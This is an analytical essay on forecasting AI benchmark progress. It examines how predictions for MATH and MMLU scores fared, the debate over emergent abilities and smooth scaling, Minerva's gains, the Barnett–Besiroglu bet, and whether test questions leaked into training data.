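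AI scores changed often and quickly. A forecast of "no change" made in mid-2022 would have missed the MATH score at the end of 2024 by more than 40 points and given Olympiad gold no chance. The institute pooled its comparison across subjects, so the trend rule's performance on AI has to be calculated from the scores, and the result depends on how one draws the line. One year ahead, the straight line was 15.5 points too high on MATH and 4.5 points too low on MMLU. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were closer on both, though only narrowly on MMLU. Beyond one year the straight line becomes useless, because it would have put MATH above 100% by the end of 2023 and MMLU above 100% by the autumn of 2024.

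The alternative is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. MATH went from −2.60 to 0.01 in just under 16 months, or about 0.165 a month. Continuing at that pace gives

0.01 + 12 × 0.165 = 1.99, or 88%, in June 2023, and

0.01 + 30 × 0.165 = 4.96, or 99.3%, at the start of 2025.

The actual scores were 69.6% and 94.8%. The log-odds line was even further off than the straight one after a year, but less than five points too high after two and a half years. It rests on only two published scores, the second a large jump from the first, so its later accuracy may be luck. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) developed a more careful rule from the records of people who race to finish video games, and its forecasts beat the paper's baseline on machine-learning benchmarks. The paper also concludes that sudden large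 improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

### How the Metaculus crowd moved on MATH

The score of 94.8% comes from a Metaculus question that ran for nearly the whole period. Matthew Barnett (2021) posted *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on 13 December 2021, asking users to forecast the record by the start of 2025. The published record was then 6.9%, and the Hypermind forecasters had recently given a median forecast of 52% for June 2025.

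By July 2022, after Minerva, the Metaculus median on its companion question was 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The June 2025 figure was 36 points higher than the median a different crowd had given for the same date less than a year earlier. By August 2023, with GPT-4's results known, the Metaculus median for June 2024 was close to 90%. Barnett's question closed on 1 January 2025 with 76 participants and a community forecast of 95%.

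That last figure is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the question stayed open until the day it resolved and anyone could look up the scores already published. The July 2022 medians are a fairer test. They imply about 85% or 86% for the start of 2025, roughly nine points too low. This means the crowd expected the best AI system to fail on about 14% of the test, nearly three times the actual 5%. The median for June 2025 was also too low, since the record passed it six months early. The same crowd came within about four points on both tests a year ahead. Over two and a half years it was again too pessimistic, though by far less than the forecasters of 2021.

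### Why the experts led

On all four AI outcomes, the specialists gave a higher probability to what happened than the superforecasters did. This was the opposite of Steinhardt's impression in 2022, and he offered several reasons for the change.

The experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. This probably explains part of the gap in the first stage, when the news was days or weeks old. It cannot explain much of the gap in October. By then participants were quoting the score to one another, and the experts' final forecasts were still better on Steinhardt's check.

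Effort helps explain why the experts of 2022 did better than those Steinhardt had talked to in hallways. A survey from the same summer supports this. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) describe how Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They expected that it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did it within months. Those researchers filled in a questionnaire, whereas the tournament's experts had months to argue. But the superforecasters had just as long and were more likely to stay to the end, so effort does not explain why they did worse than the experts.

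Selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and argued that a specialist willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction is probably more open to unorthodox ideas than most colleagues. Another pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about advanced AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. People with that background may have expected rapid progress before they saw any MATH scores. If so, their more accurate forecasts for 2024 would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general can foresee.

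The climate questions give another reason to doubt that the experts did better on AI because they knew more about it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, but both expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This tendency made the experts more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on the climate ones, and it explains the AI results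 at least as well as superior knowledge of AI does.

The tournament asked what the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost. According to a reader who checked the full report, the experts started far above the superforecasters and lowered their estimates after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Both groups ended between $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

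## What smooth can mean, and whether these records were smooth

Many researchers called AI progress smooth in the same years that forecasters were missing the MATH score by tens of points. Both can be true, because people use the word for several different plots. One shows a model's training loss (how badly it predicts text) against its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Another shows the score on a single test against compute. Forecasters in contests predict a third, the best published score on a test over time. Some researchers also average scores from many tests and plot the result over time.

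A curve is smooth if it has no steps that are large compared with its earlier pace. Smoothness depends on the scale and the horizontal axis, so a rise that is gradual on one choice can be abrupt on another. MMLU scores look abrupt when plotted against compute but fairly even when plotted against time. MATH was almost the opposite case, since scores were nearly flat against model size in the first models tested, and then the published record jumped in a single day.

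### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 80% gives 0.22, and 100% gives zero. Developers train the model by adjusting it to lower its average loss over a large body of varied text.

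Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out how regular that average is. If developers increase compute, data and model size together in the right proportions, the loss follows a power law, which means that every tenfold increase multiplies it by about the same factor. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the results lie very close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

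Individual abilities did not improve so evenly, and Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. In a test of program writing, a family of Google models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of their programs that worked then rose from 6% to 13% as the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

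Ganguli's team compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model might produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves. Suppose forty tests each jump from 0% to 100%, one test each month. Their average then rises in a straight line, by 2.5 points a month.

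The researchers had so few models to compare that they could have missed more gradual improvement in these examples. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so addition may have improved gradually across sizes that nobody trained. The gap is wider for MMLU, where the full Gopher model is at least 46 times as large as the Gopher models below 6 billion parameters.

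### How a steady gain can look sudden

Scoring rules can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be correct, and a model's chance of getting each step right does not depend on the others. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of such problems. If its accuracy per step rises to 95%, it solves 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

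*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same arithmetic in a simple model that connects the loss to a test score. If the loss on a step is ℓ, the chance of getting that step right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting ten such steps right is e^(−10ℓ). The table below uses made-up numbers in which the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

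| Relative model size | Loss per step | One step right | All ten steps right | Average wrong steps out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Someone who counts wrong steps sees an improvement in every row, but someone who marks only the final answer sees two models that fail almost completely, followed by a rapid climb. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see. On 100 problems, the smallest model would get 0.03 right on average, so it would almost certainly score zero, and a reader might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

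MATH marks only the final answer, so the calculation is relevant to its record. If every MATH problem took ten independent steps, a score of 6.9% would correspond to 77% accuracy per step, and a score of 50.3% would correspond to 93%. The rise looks smaller per step but does not disappear, because the error rate per step would have had to fall from 23% to 7%, a reduction of more than two thirds, in under sixteen months. Real problems vary in length, and their steps are not independent, since a model may correct a mistake, or one mistake may make the next more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation.

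### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over these jumps under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, performance stays near the level of guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

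Their survey lists more than twenty abilities with the scale at which each first appeared. GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, but it needed about 3 × 10²³ for four- and five-digit numbers and for MMLU. Gopher and Chinchilla rose well above guessing on MMLU at about 5 × 10²³. Some techniques also helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on math word problems only when training compute was at least about 10²³ operations.

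One case in the survey shows how flat scores can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion parameters, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM beat guessing without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

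Wei and colleagues had already written that marking only exact answers might disguise small, compounding improvements as a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on tests in which the model only has to pick an option. They then measured the loss on six tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores stayed close to chance. But they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

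Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford went further and argued in 2023 that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They collected answers from the GPT-3 family on two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they marked the whole answer right or wrong, scores jumped with model size on problems with four- or five-digit answers. They then marked the same answers by how many changes it would take to correct them, and performance improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under right-or-wrong marking.

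They also analysed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of its hand-labelled cases of emergence occurred under two of the 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, a Google model whose answers were available, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice scoring with the Brier score, which rewards a model for putting more probability on the right option. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where none had been known, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

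The arithmetic experiment is convincing because the answers stayed the same and only the marking changed. The scoring explanation is weaker for multiple-choice tests. A model scores nothing on a question until it ranks the right option first, so gradual improvement on that question shows up as a sudden jump. But MMLU has thousands of questions of differing difficulty, and its total would jump only if models began answering many of them correctly at about the same size. The wide gaps in size between the models that laboratories trained may explain more of the MMLU jump than the scoring does.

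A smoother measure also doesn't by itself help forecast the harsher one. Forecasters in the 2021 contest had to predict exact-answer accuracy on MATH. Even if they knew that accuracy per step was improving steadily, they would still have needed its current value, its rate of improvement, and the number of steps in a typical problem.

The argument continued after 2023. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a paper on whether these abilities are just in-context learning, meaning a model's use of the instructions and examples in its prompt. Meanwhile, enough scores had accumulated to examine many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each AI model a single number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty,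 and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two.

The curve fit fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Scores on a single test are therefore fairly regular once we know how capable each model is on other tests, which is evidence against the idea that abilities appear without warning. But the researchers fitted each curve after many scores were in. They also say that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because models still score near zero on most of them, and such scores give little information about where the curve will start to rise.

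### Scores on a log-odds scale

An S-shaped curve is easier to work with in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Ho and colleagues' curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging it gives

log-odds of the score = α(C − D).

If capability rises by the same amount each year, the score follows an S-curve in percentage points and a straight line in log-odds. Each step of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.7. As log-odds rise from −3 to 3 in steps of 1, the score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, which makes sense if the last questions on a test are the hardest.

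Since α differs between tests, a gain of 1 in log-odds on MATH may not be equivalent to a gain of 1 on MMLU. Where guessing earns points, as on MMLU, the curve starts above zero, so it is better to convert the score into the share of answers a system would have to know before taking log-odds. Mistakes in a test's answer key keep the best possible score below 100%, so log-odds near the top reflect those mistakes as much as the models.

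Even in log-odds, scores on a test of long problems can also rise faster than the skills the test depends on. If a ten-step problem counts as solved only when every step is right, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% increases the log-odds of getting a step right by 1.56 and the log-odds of solving the whole problem by 2.52.

### The MATH record

| Date | Best published MATH score | Log-odds | System |
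|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | GPT-2 with extra mathematical training |
| 30 June 2022 | 50.3% | 0.01 | Minerva |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 0.83 | GPT-4 with extra mathematical training |
| August 2023 | 84.3% | 1.68 | GPT-4 running computer code (disputed under the rules) |
| 1 January 2025 | 94.8% | 2.90 | Score that settled the Metaculus question |

The last row gives the record as of the day the Metaculus question closed, and models may have set other records in the sixteen months before that.

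The later part of the record is much straighter in log-odds. In percentage points, progress seems to slow after 2022, because the score gained 43 points in one step and then took two and a half years to gain another 44. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.6 up to and including 30 June 2022 and by 2.9 afterwards.

They do not remove the step itself. Over the whole period the record rose by 5.5, or about 0.12 a month. On 30 June 2022 it rose by 2.6 in one day, which would take nearly 22 months at that average pace.

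The step is this large partly because nobody published a better score for a long time. If someone had published davinci-002's 19.1%, or −1.44 in log-odds, before Minerva came out, the record would have gone from −2.60 to −1.44 and then to 0.01. The second step, about 1.5, still equals a year of average progress and is larger than any later step in the table.

Plotting scores against model size does not make the record smooth either. GPT-2's scores rose slowly with size, but that trend did not predict later results. Google built Minerva from PaLM, and both have 540 billion parameters, but PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH and Minerva scored 50.3%. The difference came from extra training and a better way of getting answers out of the model, and the starting score had understated what models could do.

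The claim that progress on MATH was smooth holds only within a single family of models trained and tested in the same way, and the evidence for it is a handful of scores below 7%. The published record was not smooth in 2022, either in percentage points or in log-odds. It rose more evenly afterward, although a change in what models were allowed to use, such as running code, still moved it by 0.85 in log-odds within weeks.

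### The MMLU record

Because guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU, the log-odds in this table are those of the share of answers known.

| Date | Best published MMLU score | Share known | Log-odds of share known | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 48.9% | 32% | −0.76 | UnifiedQA |
| 8 December 2021 | 60.0% | 47% | −0.13 | Gopher |
| 29 March 2022 | 67.5% | 57% | 0.27 | Chinchilla |
| October 2022 | 75.2% | 67% | 0.71 | Flan-PaLM |
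| March 2023 | 86.4% | 82% | 1.51 | GPT-4 |

The MMLU record rose in four steps of 0.63, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.80, which are much more even than the steps on MATH. The largest step, to GPT-4, is less than twice the average of the other three. Laboratories routinely reported MMLU scores for each new general model, so the public record stayed close to what the best systems could do. But several strong models came out in 2021 and 2022 without a MATH score.

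The pace still more than doubled. The record took over a year to rise by 0.63, then rose by 1.64 in the fifteen months after Gopher. A forecaster in August 2021 had only the first row and could not have estimated a pace from it, let alone a change of pace.

Progress on MMLU looks abrupt when scores are plotted against training compute. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. In late 2021, a plot of only the smaller models' scores would have shown a flat line at 25%. The record score still rose fairly smoothly over time because different laboratories released ever larger models every few months, and none of the early records came from a model that scored at the guessing level.

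The plot of published MMLU records by date therefore has the best claim to be smooth, as long as smooth allows for acceleration. The plot of score against compute is not smooth across the model sizes that laboratories tested, but this conclusion is tentative because no one has scores for the sizes in between.

### An average that bends

An average over many tests should be steadier than any single test, because scores on different tests jump at different times. Epoch AI maintains such an average, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Ho and colleagues' method. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

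The index of the best model is smooth in that it has few large jumps, but it does not follow one straight line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024 fit the records best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year after. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, and Epoch's headline figure is an acceleration of 90%.

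Seventeen points are few for identifying a change of pace. When Epoch randomly resampled its data, the middle 90% of results put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3.1 times and the date of the break between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 90% of the resampled datasets on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. Epoch did not compare it with a curve that accelerates gradually. Ho and colleagues also tested their own method of detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. In the historical data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also dated to spring 2024, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for a detection.

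Other measures make a false alarm less likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data not used to fit them, on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a combined score on mathematics tests, the index, and the research group METR's estimate of the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Two separate lines described all three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to write out long chains of working before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

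This suggests that the spring 2024 date for the break may be an artefact of the method. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the supposed break. Epoch's earlier analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. On 12 September 2024 these lines are 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at 6 points a year. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to join will therefore put the bend in early 2024, even if the records actually jumped that September.

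The individual records are consistent with a jump. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score on the index rose by about 4 points in fifteen months. In the next six months it rose by almost 13, as o1-mini and then the full o1 set new records. From then until June 2026 it climbed at a nearly constant rate, with no step larger than 4 points. So the average rose smoothly both before and after the new method arrived, but at different speeds. The change is visible in the average because the new method raised scores on many tests at once.

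The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not represent the same amount of extra intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. The statistical model behind the index sets the size of its points, so a straight line on it does not prove that ability rose by equal amounts each year. The same is true of log-odds, because both scales assume an S-curve. The post also points out that the tests are not independent of the models, since each influences the other.

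Whether a bend appears can depend on the choice of tests. The three measures on which progress sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to the trial-and-error training that companies use for reasoning models. Epoch found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that companies had not aimed their training at such conditions, but it also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break with confidence.

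## The starting score understated what models could do

Forecasters in 2021 started from the MATH record of 6.9%, which showed only what one university group had achieved with the models it could get. Google's Minerva paper reports scores with and without several of its improvements, which allows a rough account of where the later 43-point gain came from.

### From PaLM to 50.3%

Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google started with PaLM models of 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. They trained each one further on a dataset of technical text containing 21 billion tokens from scientific papers and 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas, and they kept the formulas in their original notation. The largest model trained for 29 days but processed only 26 billion tokens, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

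At test time they showed each model four sample problems with worked solutions, which led it to write out its own working before answering. They also sampled many answers to each problem (64 from the largest model, 256 from the others) and submitted the most common one.

This majority vote helps because correct attempts agree on one answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but out of 64 attempts, about 19 will give the right answer and only four or five will give any particular wrong one, so the right answer wins the vote. Voting fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

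| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | With mathematical training, one answer | With mathematical training, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the bottom row, PaLM itself adds 1.9 points to the starting 6.9%, the mathematical training adds 24.8 and the vote adds 16.7. The training is also the largest step in log-odds, at 1.66, compared with 0.26 for PaLM and 0.69 for the vote.

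No fixed share of the gain can be credited to model size, because its effect depended on the other two ingredients, the mathematical training and the vote. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points to plain PaLM's score, but 24.9 points for models that had both. Even the smallest Minerva, with about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored more than three times the old record.

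The paper has no MATH score for the same model with and without worked solutions in the prompt. The nearest comparison is between two OpenAI models. In 2021 the largest GPT-3 scored 5.2% when its prompt contained only questions and final answers, and davinci-002 scored 19.1% with Minerva's prompt, which included worked solutions. OpenAI had also changed the model between the two tests, so the prompt can explain only part of the 14-point gap. Worked solutions did little for PaLM, which scored 8.8% with them in its prompt.

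A marking program that accepts equivalent forms of an answer, such as 1/√3 for √3/3, raised scores by about one percentage point. Fine-tuning (extra training on the benchmark's own training problems) raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, but did not improve the score of the same-size Minerva model.

Minerva's own scores also understated what it could do. For 84.5% of the problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter model's 256 answers was correct. Some of these were right by luck despite bad reasoning, but Lewkowycz's team estimated that the figure would still be above 68% without them. The vote among the answers was right for only 43.4% of the problems, and picking the answer the model assigned the highest probability was right for about 24%.

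### The baseline of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues had good reasons for testing mostly small models. They could train GPT-2 freely, but its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI let outside users fine-tune GPT-3 only up to 13 billion parameters, and they could not first train it on a large body of mathematical text. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 5.6% (5.2% elsewhere in the paper). They could prompt the 175-billion-parameter version but not fine-tune it. The example problems in the prompt showed only final answers because full solutions would not fit, and the model had 20 tokens for its answer.

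In "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", GPT-2's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its working, probably because an early mistake led to errors in the steps after it. In another experiment, a smaller GPT-2 got only about 40% right even when given the whole official solution except the final answer. The paper said written solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes, and they later did.

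"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported mixed results on training text. A 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on the paper's mathematics exercises matched a GPT-3 130 times its size that had not been trained on them, so mathematical text clearly helped. But adding three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website gave a GPT-2 model a score of 6.0%, against 6.2% with the exercises alone. Nothing in the results suggested that a larger model would gain 25 points from ordinary mathematical writing.

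"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that progress on MATH needed new algorithms more than bigger models, because its trend line rose by about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size and reached 40% only at 10³⁵ parameters. On that line, a model with 540 billion parameters should score 10.2%. PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%, so the prediction from size alone was about right.

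The same calculation gives a very different answer for Minerva. Its single-answer scores rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size overall, and by about 6 between the two largest models. At those rates, a score of 40% would take between two and five trillion parameters (2 to 5 × 10¹²). The 2021 slope was so shallow because the models were solving almost nothing, which made it a poor guide to how size would matter after better training. Majority voting could fairly count as an algorithmic advance, but the MATH paper had already tried training on mathematical text, on a smaller scale.

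### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

Some of the people who trusted the test's reputation put money on it. Matthew Barnett had posted the Metaculus question on MATH in December 2021. The following April, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post on the forum LessWrong that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a fixed date:

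- an AI system scores above 80% in every one of MMLU's 57 subjects;
- one scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator or a program that runs code;
- a laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers;
- a system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- a system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
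- a robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and asked for three-to-one odds in their favour for 1 January 2030. Results would not count if the model had seen test questions in training. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

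After Minerva, Barnett put his chances at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even point for each bet. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Neither concession meant that the conditions had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he was very likely to lose and preferred to settle early. They would probably have lost the 2026 bet anyway, since by July 2025 AI systems had passed 90% on MATH and reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, though the bet's exact terms leave some room for argument.

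Barnett's main conclusion from the result was that "the MATH dataset turned out to be surprisingly easy", and he said he had not found language models surprisingly good at mathematics. Before Minerva, he had relied on what other people said about the test and on the hard examples they quoted. When he downloaded the problems afterwards, he found many that needed only a standard formula, some so simple that the online calculator Wolfram Alpha could solve them. He later estimated that about 80% were of this kind. He also noted that the old record came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and said that nobody had fine-tuned anything larger, which overlooks the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. He brought forward his median date for AI as capable as people across the board by only a few years.

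A reader who had bet against Barnett agreed that Minerva mostly showed what existing models could already do, but thought this was a reason for a larger change of mind, because it meant the two men had misjudged the models of the time as well as future progress. He offered a second bet on something other than MATH. Barnett replied that seeing models solve routine problems should not change his mind much if he had already believed they could, though some harder problems that Minerva solved had changed it a little. He declined the second bet, saying that he had been careless with the first and did not want to do the research for a replacement.

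The evidence on difficulty partly supports Barnett. Nearly three quarters of the test problems are below the top difficulty level, and the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model solved many of them. But the computer science student who disliked mathematics solved only 8 of 20 problems, with three minutes for each, which would be surprising if 80% of the test were routine. Hendrycks's group also wrote that standard school methods would not solve most of the problems directly.

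An easy benchmark cannot fully explain the gains on MATH, because models also improved on tests with no reputation for being easy. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave Minerva Poland's national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 students take each year. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, equal to the national average for 2021, and the largest model scored 65%. They also collected 272 problems from university courses in subjects such as chemistry and astronomy. PaLM solved 7.1% of these and Minerva solved 30.8%.

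### How much was there to measure in August 2021?

The reader's argument depends on how capable the models of 2021 really were, and the Minerva paper allows rough estimates of this at three levels of effort.

The easiest method was better prompting, which required no new training. PaLM scored 8.8% with worked solutions in its prompt. GPT-3 was smaller and older, so it probably would have scored no higher with the same prompt. Voting multiplied the Minerva models' scores by 1.5 to 1.8. The same gain would have raised PaLM's score to between 13% and 16%, so about 15% is a reasonable ceiling for prompting and voting in 2021.

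The next level of effort was to train a modest model on mathematical text. The smallest Minerva model trained for two weeks on about an eighth of the hardware used for the largest, and reached 25.4% with voting. Models of roughly its size existed in 2021, and so did most of the text. A laboratory that had done this could plausibly have published a score in the low twenties before the forecasters gave their answers, although the smaller models of 2021 may have been worse starting points than PaLM, the model Minerva was built from.

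The most expensive method was to give the same treatment to a model as large as GPT-3. The next smaller and next larger Minerva models scored 43.4% and 50.3%. GPT-3 was trained on less text than PaLM, so it would probably have scored lower than these figures suggest, but a score above 30% seems likely. Only OpenAI could have done this with GPT-3.

Perhaps half the rise was achievable in August 2021 by anyone who had the hardware and thought of prompting models to write out their working, then taking a majority vote on their answers. Coming up with these methods was part of the difficulty. Researchers were already sampling many computer programs and filtering out the bad ones, but the main papers on the prompting method came out in late 2021 and early 2022, and majority voting on written solutions appeared in 2022. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was about what prompting and voting alone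 might have achieved with the models of 2021.

I would not call all of this hidden ability, because much of it came from new training. Results on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, help separate the two. PaLM already solved 56.5% of those problems when its prompt included worked examples, and the mathematical training raised this by only 2.3 points. The same training added 24.8 points on MATH. In early 2022, PaLM could apparently already follow a chain of simple steps but lacked practice with the notation and techniques of harder problems.

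### MMLU had less to uncover

Hidden ability explains much less of the forecasting error on MMLU than on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, where the gains had different causes.

| Step | Gain on MATH | Gain on MMLU science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters | 7.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Mathematical training of the largest model | 24.8 points | 5.2 points |
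| Majority vote | 16.7 points | 11.1 points, including a switch to worked solutions |

The smallest PaLM scored 22.0% on these subjects, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 58.7% with the standard prompt. Most of MMLU tests knowledge, and larger models pick up more of it from general text. A better prompt also helps little when the answer is one letter out of four.

The MMLU record rose the same way. Gopher and Chinchilla set their records as new general models, without majority voting. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on several times as much text. The published 2020 record also understated what models could do. A reader of the bet post quoted 54% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, about five points higher. Even starting from 54%, the record rose more than 13 points by June 2022, and forecasters could have predicted that rise only by predicting better models.

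### Had the questions leaked?

Both tests draw on material that was already online. If the questions and answers were in the training text, models could have scored well by remembering them. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) lists MATH among the benchmarks vulnerable to this problem.

Leakage is more common for MMLU than for MATH. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that leakage has grown over time and affected over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The search tool in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's entries in one large collection of web text up to 2022. A 500-problem sample of MATH was relatively clean.

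Finding a question in the training text does not show that a model memorised it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately put copies of the MATH test into the training text of small models. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, while about a hundred copies raised them to nearly 100%. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test.

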